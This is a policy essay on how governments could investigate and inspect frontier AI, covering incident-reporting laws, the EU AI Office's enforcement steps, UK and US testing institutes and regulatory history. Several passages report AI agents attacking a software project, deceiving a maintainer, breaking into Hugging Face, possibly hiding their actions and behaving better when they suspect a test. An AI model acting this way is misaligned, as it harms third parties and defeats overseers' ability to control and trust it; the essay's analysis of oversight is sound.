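### When the investigator is also a party

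The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had more freedom to experiment when it investigated its own incident. In a test it ran in July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and tried to deceive its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. In October it published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*.

The institute could rerun the scenario with the same model, which METR could not do with OpenAI's internal model. Claude attacked no less often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. So a misunderstanding about whom it would hurt probably doesn't explain the attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may have behaved better because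 they suspected a test.

However, the institute had run the test with internet access on and some safeguards off. Its own staff then had to judge those decisions, and they had an obvious reason to examine the model more closely than their own choices. Anthropic published its own assessment, but it had built the model. In the NTSB's system, both organizations would have been parties to the investigation, supplying experts and running experiments while someone else decided on the cause.

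### Proposals for an AI accident board

In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modeled partly on the NTSB. The United States created a similar body for cybersecurity in 2022, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which brought together officials and company experts to study major breaches. In 2024 the board blamed a Chinese intrusion into government email on a series of avoidable errors at Microsoft. It did this without subpoena power, but no law of its own protected it. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese attacks on telephone companies.

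Recent proposals for AI mostly concern reporting. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) suggested a voluntary national hub, probably at NIST, where companies could report failures and whistleblowers could come forward. After the Hugging Face breach, Arnold and Llerena argued that agencies also need investigative powers, because nobody knows in advance which details will matter. METR asked companies to log every incident and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

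Congress has several bills to consider:

- Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would make the companies with the most advanced models report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce, according to the Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*. PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation, notes that the secretary could issue subpoenas and impose fines of up to $2 million per violation, counting each day separately. Nobody could use material that a company created only to prepare a report against that company.
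- A bipartisan House bill would send accident reports to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. Licensed private auditors would look for critical safety incidents, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, and violations could cost a company $1 million each.
- Senator Mark Warner's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), aims to improve how the government tracks and processes AI security and safety incidents.

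Moran's bill comes closest to the NTSB, because it combines subpoenas with some protection for companies that report. Unlike the NTSB, though, it would have the same official investigate and impose fines. An engineer at an AI company might be less open with an investigator who can fine their employer, even if the reports are protected.

There are fewer international proposals, but the example of aviation suggests that a new organization may not be necessary. Under ICAO's rules, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, and the countries where it was registered, designed and built can send representatives.

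The same arrangement could work for AI incidents that cross borders. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). In such a case, Australia would lead the investigation and the United States would help it get the company's records. The investigation would depend on American cooperation, though, and on the day of the disclosure a White House adviser warned the Security Council that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance".

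### Who has to report, and how fast?

An investigator has to hear about an incident before it can start work. The main duties to notify someone differ in what triggers them and how much time they allow:

| Rule | Who tells whom | What triggers it | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | AI company to the state's Office of Emergency Services | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days |
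| New York's RAISE Act, in effect from January 2027 | AI company to the state | A "critical safety incident", with the same definition | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | AI company to the AI Office | A serious incident, such as a death or a disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; the voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days |
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, 1986 | Government to the countries at risk and the IAEA | A release of radioactive material that could endanger another country | Immediately |

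California has a shorter deadline for emergencies. SB 53 gives a company 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority about an imminent risk of death or serious injury (text on Counsel Stack).

OpenAI publicly disclosed the hack two days after it detected the suspicious activity, sooner than any American deadline for ordinary incidents. But it may not have had to report anything. At a hearing in August, a California official said the hack "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

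Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. In July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR did not establish that they had until 26 August, 16 days after the hearing. A company could therefore need the results of an investigation to know whether it has to report the incident. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of unexpected events, signs of dangerous capabilities and security failures, whether or not anyone was hurt.

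With a broader definition, the length of the deadline would have mattered. OpenAI discovered on 5 July that agents had taken control of an internal service. A 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 8 July, three days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. A 15-day deadline would have allowed OpenAI to wait until 20 July, a week after the break-in ended. A state office might not have done anything useful in three days, but it could at least have asked whether the tests should continue. OpenAI now wants California to toughen the law (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*).

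European law has a similar gap. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models mainly apply to models that a company has put on the EU market, and the model that drove the attack was an internal prototype.

### The US–China channel

In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, with talks on AI to follow in November. The Chinese statement gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The announcement did not specify what counts as an incident, whether the channel covers military AI, which officials would send and receive messages, how quickly they must do so or what they must disclose.

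The nuclear convention answers most of these questions. When the reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government told no other country. Two days later, workers at a Swedish power plant detected the radiation, and Moscow admitted the accident that evening. Governments adopted the convention five months later. A country that has a serious accident must report the accident's nature, time and exact location, then supply details such as the suspected cause and the amount of radioactive material released. Each member also names a contact point that other members can reach at any hour. The convention has no penalties, and countries may choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

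Hugging Face's position was somewhat like Sweden's after the Chernobyl accident, because it noticed the damage before it knew the source. But wind patterns and the mix of radioactive particles pointed to a Soviet reactor within hours, while Hugging Face learned who had attacked it only when OpenAI called. If AI agents from an American company broke into a Chinese government network, China might take it for a deliberate attack. Quickly telling China that it was an accident could prevent retaliation, if China believed it.

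The US government could send that message only if it knew about the accident. In July, OpenAI itself took six days after the attack to detect suspicious activity, and no comprehensive federal AI law required it to tell the government. The channel will work much better if both countries first make their own companies report such incidents quickly.

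## Which of the four roles do the bodies built by the EU, Britain and the United States fill?

A government that orders AI companies to report incidents also needs a body that can check the reports. Stix tried out the four roles on an invented body of this kind, a European AI Agency, and sketched it once in each role:

- As a coordinator, the agency would have the EU's 27 member states as its founding members and help their national authorities apply the AI Act consistently.
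- As an analyzer, it would collect data on how well the law was working. If the outside firms that assess high-risk AI were too slow, for example, it could recommend approving more of them. It could also be an observatory that tracks progress in AI.
- As a developer, it would look for risky new uses of AI and propose adding them to the law's list of high-risk systems.
- As an investigator, it would check that those outside firms all applied equally high standards.

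The European Parliament asked for an AI agency in 2017 and again in 2019. In 2021, Stix thought it fairly likely that one would be on the horizon by 2031. So far, the EU has instead divided the work among five kinds of body.

### What the AI Act created

| Body | Articles of the AI Act | Who belongs to it | Role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Board | 65 and 66 | One representative from each member state | Coordinator |
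| Scientific panel | 68 and 90 | 60 independent experts | Analyzer |
| Advisory forum | 67 | Companies, civil society groups, researchers and some EU bodies | Closest to an analyzer |
| AI Office | 64 and 88 to 93 | European Commission staff | Inspector of general-purpose models; developer of rules |
| National market surveillance authorities | 70 and 74 | Officials in each member state | Inspectors of most other AI systems |

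The AI Board is clearly a coordinator. It helps national authorities interpret the law in the same way and share what they learn, and its recommendations are not binding. The advisory forum gives the Commission and the board technical advice and the views of people the law affects. It is a weak analyzer because many of its members represent particular interests.

The scientific panel is a stronger candidate. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* dates its appointment to 1 June 2026. The panel advises the AI Office and national authorities on risks, on how to evaluate models and on which models need the strictest rules. It can also send the AI Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert, which can start an investigation.

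The AI Office is the most powerful of the five, but it is a department of the European Commission, so when it uses a power, it is legally the Commission that acts. An agency like the European Medicines Agency, by contrast, has its own legal identity and management board. The AI Office also helps write guidelines and oversaw the drafting of the code of practice for general-purpose models.

National authorities handle most AI products that companies sell or use in their countries, and can impose fines of up to 7 percent of worldwide turnover for banned practices. Member states had until August 2025 to name these authorities, but many were late. A year later, the European Commission was still reminding member states, in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, to designate authorities properly and give them enough resources.

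Two of the jobs Stix imagined for the agency stayed with existing institutions. The Commission decides whether to add new uses to the high-risk list, under Article 7. National governments supervise the outside firms that assess high-risk systems, though Article 37 lets the Commission investigate a firm whose competence it doubts. Only the developer version of Stix's agency has no real counterpart, because nobody outside the Commission has the job of proposing rules that the Commission hasn't asked for.

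### From an alert to a fine

Suppose a company with €20 billion in yearly sales releases a general-purpose model in the EU. Members of the scientific panel then find that the model gives unusually good help to people attacking power grids. The case could go through five steps:

1. Alert. The panel votes on whether to send a qualified alert. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, carries the panel's rules, which call for at least a simple majority, or 31 experts if all 60 vote. Under Article 90, as ai-act-law.eu reproduces it, the panel must have reason to suspect a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that the model belongs in the strictest category. It has to describe the facts and give its reasons. The AI Office informs the AI Board, and may then use its powers to look into the matter, but it doesn't have to.
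2. Documents. Under Article 91 the AI Office can demand technical documentation, results of safety tests and summaries of the training data.
3. Evaluation. If the documents aren't enough, or the panel has sent an alert, Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can ask for access through the company's interface for programmers or by other technical means, including the source code.
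4. Measures. Under Article 93 the Commission can require the company to obey the law or reduce the risk. In the most extreme case it can restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The company can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding before closing the matter.
5. Fine. The AI Office can propose a fine, but the Commission has to adopt it. Article 101 sets the maximum at 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In this case the limit would be €600 million. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the company can then appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

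*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes most of these steps, but gives a maximum fine of 1 percent of turnover for a company that ignores a request for information or refuses access. That figure comes from the Act's rules on misleading national authorities. For general-purpose models, Article 101 applies the 3 percent limit to these refusals too. With a lower limit, a company with something to hide might save money by refusing to cooperate.

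Withdrawal is probably a bigger threat than the fine. If the company made a quarter of its sales in the EU and they all depended on this model, leaving the market would lose it €5 billion a year. Seven weeks off sale would then cost it more than the maximum fine. The Commission would hesitate to order a withdrawal, though, because European businesses that had built products on the model would suffer too.

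The procedure also partly solves a problem Stix saw with analyzers, that they depend on others for private information. The scientific panel can't demand a company's records, but it can ask the Commission to demand them on its behalf. The Commission decides whether the request is justified, so the panel still depends on the Commission, but not on the company's goodwill.

### The first four months

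The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and it has used only the mildest of them. The Commission says informal "technical compliance dialogues" remain its first choice, and it reserves formal powers for cases where the dialogues aren't sufficient. Foo reported on 31 July, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that officials were already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's hacking incidents.

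The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies with the most advanced models received extra questions. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, had found supervision very cooperative before the requests.

In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had asked companies how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, after which the company risks a fine.

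The AI Office then judged that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about the hacking incidents were insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Euronews. By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). Officially, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. It had not fined anyone under these powers.

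The investigations would raise the question of whether the AI Act applies, because it exempts research and both companies' agents escaped during tests. Stanciuc relates that people familiar with the plans told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Legal experts had questioned in October whether the Act covers such research. If the companies successfully argue that it doesn't, the AI Office will have little say over what happens before a release.

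The nearest guide to how long an AI case is likely to take is the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms that the Commission also enforces. Its rules for the largest platforms began to apply in August 2023, and the Commission opened a case against the social network X that December. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, the first fine under the law. At the same pace, an AI case that opened this winter would end around the start of 2029. The Commission might move faster because it has already collected evidence, or slower because it has no earlier AI cases to follow.

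Staff numbers are another reason to expect slow progress. Before the powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that would use the new powers. McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reported that the office was adding another 38 to monitor AI companies. If all of them joined that unit, it would have 74 people. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

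Company insiders can help the new staff find problems. McNeil reports that the Commission can interview company employees during investigations and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. But someone still has to check what informants report, and few people outside AI companies know how to evaluate a frontier model. The AI Office is still asking for advice on one method, "embedded evaluations" of the riskiest models, and invited experts to a workshop on it in the European Commission's *Call for participants*.

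### Who wrote and signed the code of practice

The AI Act requires companies with the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm, but doesn't specify what this involves in practice. Article 56 therefore requires the AI Office to encourage a code of practice. The office invited companies, researchers, civil society groups and others to take part, and nearly a thousand did. It appointed 13 independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, took comments on each, and finished in July 2025, more than two months late.

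The final code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third applies only to companies with the most advanced models and, among other things, asks them to decide who is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a company has to assign four jobs: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the people who manage them, and providing assurance that the risk management system works. The company must also give the people in these jobs enough staff, money, information and computing power. An inspector can check this kind of rule from documents and interviews, without predicting what a model will do.

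More than two dozen companies signed the code in the first weeks, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese AI company was on the first list of signatories.

Signing is voluntary, but Meta still has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Christoph notes that the Commission promised to place more trust in signatories, while others could expect more requests for information. The August requests may already reflect that difference. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission hadn't written to every company, because it had been in close dialogue with some for months. She didn't name the companies it had contacted, so outsiders can't check whether refusing to sign brought Meta more scrutiny.

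The EU therefore relied on a temporary group of experts, hosted by the Commission, to fill the role of developer of rules. The experts had some independence, and the companies had every chance to object. But the group finished its work when the code came out, and only the Commission has a standing duty to notice when the code is outdated and draft a replacement.

### What the omnibus changed

EU legislators reached a provisional deal on the "digital omnibus" amendments on 7 May 2026. The amendments delayed the rules for high-risk systems but did not change the August date for general-purpose models. Those on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*.

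The amendments also moved some inspection work from national authorities to the AI Office, which now supervises AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. For example, the AI Office supervises a chatbot that OpenAI offers based on its own model. If a Spanish company builds a chatbot on OpenAI's model, a Spanish authority normally supervises the chatbot, while the AI Office supervises the model.

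This should prevent 27 authorities from reaching different conclusions about the same product, but it also gives the small AI Office more work. The omnibus added a ban, which applies from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The AI Office will have to enforce the ban for the systems it supervises. Different staff may handle these cases and investigations of hacking agents, but they compete for the same budget.

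### Testing by agreement in London and Washington

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the US Commerce Department renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June.

| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI |
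| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main task | Supervise general-purpose models under the AI Act | Test frontier models and study how to make them safer | Test models for security risks and help develop voluntary standards |
| Resources | 140 staff before August 2026, 40 of them on AI safety | About £66 million a year | Up to $10 million from Congress for 2024 |
| Right to demand documents or models | Yes, since August 2026 | None | None |
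| Usual way of getting access | Dialogue, backed by legal powers | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Power to stop a release | The Commission can restrict or recall a model | None | None of its own |

Both institutes are analyzers. They measure what models can do, mostly in areas such as hacking and biological weapons, and tell their governments and the companies what they find. The British institute, part of the government's science department, publishes many of its methods, pays for outside research and has tested more than 30 frontier models. CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, is the US government's main contact for AI companies that want to work with it on testing. CAISI also studies foreign models, and in September 2025 it reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less secure than American ones and performed worse.

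Neither institute can make a company cooperate. Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading companies still weren't giving the British institute their models before release, five months after several had agreed at Bletchley to let governments test them. Access improved later that year. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute in August, and the two institutes jointly tested a new model from each company before its release.

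A legal right to access may matter less than it seems. Before August 2026 the European Commission also depended on companies' voluntary cooperation. OpenAI offered it access to a new model, while Anthropic faced continued pressure to let EU institutions examine its Claude Mythos model. A Commission spokesman said the EU would make sure it got that access once its powers began, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access before then, Agence Europe reported. The British institute ran its July test on Claude Mythos 5 without any such powers.

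Companies probably cooperate with the British institute because its skilled testers find problems the companies want to know about, and because it can't fine them for what it finds. But each company decides which version of a model the testers see and for how long, and it can stop cooperating at any time. The arrangement is good for learning about models but poor for establishing whether a reluctant company has broken a rule. Britain also has no general law on frontier AI for the institute to enforce.

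### A voluntary framework and an export ban

In June 2026, US President Trump issued an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which AI companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

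The American government took two leading models off the market for 19 days in the same month as the order. The EU has a detailed law and has had formal powers for four months, but it has only sent letters so far. If bodies are judged by how quickly they can stop a model, the United States has the stronger system.

But the American system lacks most of what makes an inspector useful. No published rule set out which results would keep Anthropic's models on the market. Export controls are meant to keep technology from foreign rivals, so they are a poor basis for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. The Information reported that in November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. Other companies couldn't learn from the case what to fix, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the government had acted because of evidence, caution or a dispute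 with Anthropic.

Such a case also makes sharing models with the government less voluntary. A company that knows the government can block its model has a strong reason to hand it over early, regardless of the order's terms. That may give CAISI and other government testers better access than they ever had by agreement. But companies may share less of what they know about a model's weaknesses if they think another part of the same department could use that information to stop a release.

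The US government could have acted without keeping the order's whole procedure secret. Supporters of the order can fairly argue that the government had to do something while Congress had passed no comprehensive law on frontier AI, and that publishing exact thresholds for dangerous abilities might help attackers. But the EU publishes who may demand what, on which grounds and with what right of appeal, without revealing how to carry out an attack.

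### Illinois leaves inspection to auditors

Some American states have gone further than the federal government in writing rules. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require large frontier AI companies to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The state doesn't need its own team of model-testing experts, because private auditors will do the checking.

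That way, a state government doesn't have to compete with AI companies for the same few specialists. But auditors in most industries have a conflict of interest, because the company they check usually chooses and pays them and may drop an auditor who finds too many problems. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where the state required factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the normal system, auditors regularly reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher.

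For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, paid the auditors from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The factories also polluted less, probably because they could no longer count on a favorable report.

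Pollution is easier to remeasure than the safety of an AI model, so the effect might be smaller for AI. An auditor of an AI company also has to judge whether the company's tests were good enough, and two honest auditors could disagree. Still, the experiment suggests that the terms auditors work under will matter as much as the requirement to be audited. Illinois has until 2028 to decide how closely to watch the auditors, and someone in the state government will need enough expertise to repeat a sample of their work.

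### Which roles are thin

More institutions fill the coordinator and analyzer roles than the other two. The EU has a board for its national authorities, and all three governments belong to the international network of testing institutes. Britain's institute is probably the strongest analyzer of the three, with more money than CAISI and more experience of testing than the EU's new scientific panel. Its weakness is that companies decide what it gets to see. The EU's panel has a way to get information that companies must provide, but it had met only once when enforcement began.

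Inspection is more limited in practice than the laws suggest. Only the EU has a public body with a clear legal right to demand documents and test a frontier model, and that body has a few dozen specialists and has not completed a case. The United States has shown that it can stop a release, but it has no public inspector that checks companies against known rules. Britain has neither such rules nor such an inspector. None of the three has a permanent body for investigating AI accidents.

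Of the four roles, these bodies fill the developer of rules, in Stix's sense, the least. The Commission drafts the EU's guidelines and hosted the experts who wrote the code, CAISI helps with voluntary standards, and US state legislatures write their own laws. But the EU, Britain and the United States all lack an independent body that can decide a rule is missing, draft it and expect a serious answer. That may be tolerable in the EU, where the Commission has hundreds of officials working on digital policy and the legal right to propose laws. It is harder to defend in the United States, where the government stopped two models before it had published any rule for when it would do so.

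## Should one body hold several roles?

A government that has no independent body to draft AI rules could create one or give the job to an existing body. Stix thought that some hybrids of the four roles might work better than separate bodies.

### The case for combining

Stix suggests two ways to combine roles. An analyzer that has become expert in one subject could draft rules about it. A drafter could also investigate, because the people who wrote a rule know what counts as following it. Suppose a rule requires AI companies to warn the makers of "widely used software" about flaws, and a company warns the makers of an operating system but not the volunteers who maintain a small component inside it. The drafters know whether they meant to include such components, while a separate inspector would have to ask them or guess.

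Combining roles also saves time and staff. Separate bodies have to keep each other informed, and companies have to work out which one to deal with. If an analyzer, a drafter and an inspector each want to test models, they need three teams from a very small pool of experts. A single body could use one team for all three jobs. But Stix also warns that a large institution may find it harder to adapt to new problems than a network of small ones.

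### The case for separating

The usual objection to combining roles is that they can conflict. A body with two goals will tend to favor the one with visible results, and safety work has few because prevented accidents go unnoticed. The body may also be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. This is more likely when its own success depends on the industry's.

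Outsiders may also stop trusting what the body tells them, even when its findings are correct, because they cannot tell whether a reassuring report reflects the evidence or the body's other role.

### A regulator that wanted reactors built

In 1954 Congress gave the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) three jobs: making nuclear weapons, encouraging companies to build nuclear power plants, and protecting the public from those plants. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999* (Walker, 2000) describes how the AEC's job of encouraging companies to build plants affected its job of protecting the public.

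In 1956 a group of power companies applied to build an advanced reactor within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside safety experts reported that too little was known to be sure it could run there without endangering the public. Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, had already announced he would attend the ground-breaking. In August the commissioners approved construction by three votes to one, on condition that the companies settle the safety questions before starting the reactor. One of the three admitted they would not ordinarily do this, but said that waiting might delay "a very important program". The AEC refused to show the experts' report to Michigan's governor. In 1966, three years after the reactor started up, loose metal blocked its coolant and some of the fuel melted, though no dangerous amount of radiation escaped.

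The congressional committee that oversaw the AEC asked its staff whether to split the agency. The staff advised against it, mainly because an agency that only regulated would struggle to recruit qualified people. In 1957 Congress chose a milder reform, which required the AEC to hold public hearings on reactors and publish the outside experts' reports.

The conflict did more damage as reactors grew. In tests in late 1970 and early 1971, about 90 percent of the emergency cooling water in a small model reactor escaped through the same break that had drained the original coolant. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the result was not conclusive. But the AEC tried to keep the result from the public and even from the congressional committee, while it was seeking President Nixon's support for a new type of reactor.

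Walker, the official historian of the AEC's successor, doesn't portray the AEC as careless. It often imposed strict requirements against the industry's wishes, and most radiation experts thought it was right in a separate dispute about power plant emissions. But by then many people had stopped believing it. After one debate, a student said the government's radiation expert "sounds good but we can't believe him". The AEC's double role was only part of the reason, since the Vietnam War had damaged trust in government generally.

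By 1974, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted to split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) into separate agencies. Nixon hoped that a separate agency would license plants faster during the energy crisis. Congress made the new NRC responsible for safety and gave the AEC's other work to an energy research agency. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) follows the two successors into the early 1980s, when both survived attempts to dismantle them.

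The NRC no longer had a reason to play down dangers for the sake of new reactors, but it still missed some. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misunderstood what was happening, and about half the reactor's core melted. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together. The NRC then placed at least two inspectors at every plant and set up an office to analyze such data, adding the analyzer role that separating promotion from safety had not provided.

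### Leasing the seabed and policing it

The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Department of the Interior, leased areas of the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and enforced safety rules on the rigs. The Congressional Research Service's *Reorganization of the Minerals Management Service* notes that auditors and congressional hearings had raised concerns about the agency before the Deepwater Horizon disaster. The department's inspector general found that inspectors in one Louisiana office had accepted hunting trips and football tickets from companies. One had inspected a company's platforms while negotiating for a job with that company.

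In April 2010 a blowout destroyed the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing the largest marine oil spill in American history. A month later Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the breakup of the Minerals Management Service (MMS) because it had "three distinct and conflicting missions" (Department of the Interior's *Salazar Divides MMS's Three Conflicting Missions* (2010)). By late 2011 separate bureaus handled leasing and safety, and a third office handled revenue.

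The new safety bureau took years to improve. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the bureau was still investigating incidents under pre-disaster procedures (*Oil and Gas Management*). GAO put the restructuring on its list of high-risk government programs in 2017. It removed the restructuring in 2021, after the bureau had carried out more than 180 reform actions, according to the industry group Energy Workforce. No comparable blowout has happened in American waters since 2010, but such disasters are too rare for that to prove much.

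The government has reversed half of the breakup. In July 2026 the Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* merged leasing and safety again but left revenue separate. The department argues the two bureaus had duplicate managers and computer systems, and that one body can use its experts better across about 12,000 inspections a year. It also says reviews attributed the disaster mainly to the companies' operational failures, not to how MMS was organized.

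The savings may be real, but the second argument is weak, because catching companies' mistakes was MMS's job. *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, published by NRDC, an environmental campaign group that opposes the merger, says the independent commission on the spill found that combining leasing and safety had created dangerous conflicts of interest. Northey and Stevenson (2026), in *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, report that Democratic lawmakers have asked for an investigation of the merger. Although the department has kept the safety regulations and the director has nine months to set clear lines of authority for enforcing them, the same director is also responsible for leasing.

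In August the agency's acting director announced a move to Halliburton, the oilfield services company that had cemented the Deepwater Horizon's well (Patteson, 2026, *Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*). The head of a separate safety bureau could have taken the same job, so splitting an agency doesn't remove every route to capture. Limits on gifts and later employment address that problem more directly.

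### Why the crash investigators left the department

The National Transportation Safety Board began in 1967 inside the US Department of Transportation. It reached its own conclusions but depended on the department for money and administrative support. The department also contained the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose rules and inspections could contribute to a crash.

In June 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 airliner over Windsor, Ontario, but the pilots managed to land. The National Transportation Safety Board recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) require changes to the door and the cabin floor. The head of the FAA instead accepted the manufacturer's promise to fix the door voluntarily. In March 1974 the same kind of door failed on another DC-10 near Paris, killing all 346 people on board.

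Congress made the board fully independent from April 1975, reasoning that no agency can properly investigate accidents while it belongs to another. The board had criticized the DC-10's door while still part of the department, so earlier independence might not have saved the second aircraft. But the change made it harder for the department to pressure the board when the FAA was at fault.

The board's independence did not ensure that the FAA followed its advice. In 1988 the board asked the FAA to require fire detectors and extinguishers in certain cargo holds, and the FAA refused because of the cost. In 1996 a fire in such a hold brought down a ValuJet airliner in Florida, killing 110 people. The board listed the FAA's refusal among the causes, and the FAA issued the requirement in 1998. Publishing that conclusion would have been harder for a board that answered to the same officials as the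 FAA. The FAA had a double mandate too, until Congress removed its duty to promote air travel in 1996.

### The IAEA's two jobs

The IAEA still both promotes nuclear technology and inspects it. Its 1956 statute requires it to spread peaceful uses of atomic energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that its help serves no military purpose. It carries out safeguards inspections and also helps countries treat cancer, breed better crops and plan power plants.

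These jobs sometimes conflict. In November 2008 the IAEA's board approved helping Syria plan a nuclear power plant while the agency's inspectors were investigating whether a building Israel had bombed the year before was a secret Syrian reactor. American government auditors reported in 2009 that the IAEA had given about $55 million in technical help to Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria over eleven years.

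Governments have kept the combination because it sustains a bargain. Many developing countries have little interest in inspections but want the technical help, and they would have less reason to support the agency without it. The board can also put pressure on a country by withholding aid, as it did in 2007 when it suspended more than 20 projects in Iran. Ho and colleagues' idea of offering access to AI only to countries that accept rules relies on a similar bargain.

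The IAEA's conflict is also milder than the AEC's was. The IAEA doesn't license reactors, and its inspectors look mainly for missing material. Separate departments run aid and inspections, and the aid depends largely on voluntary contributions. In 2011, less than three years after approving the help for Syria, the board reported the country to the Security Council over the suspected reactor. This is some evidence that aid didn't stop the inspectors, though we can't tell from one case how often it made them more cautious.

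### Which combinations are risky?

The Atomic Energy Commission and the Minerals Management Service got into trouble because each regulated an industry's safety while also promoting that industry. Promotion is not one of Stix's four roles. The reforms that split up the two agencies did not separate writing rules from enforcing them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission still does both. The two cases are therefore weak evidence against Stix's hybrids, but strong evidence against letting an inspector promote or build what it inspects.

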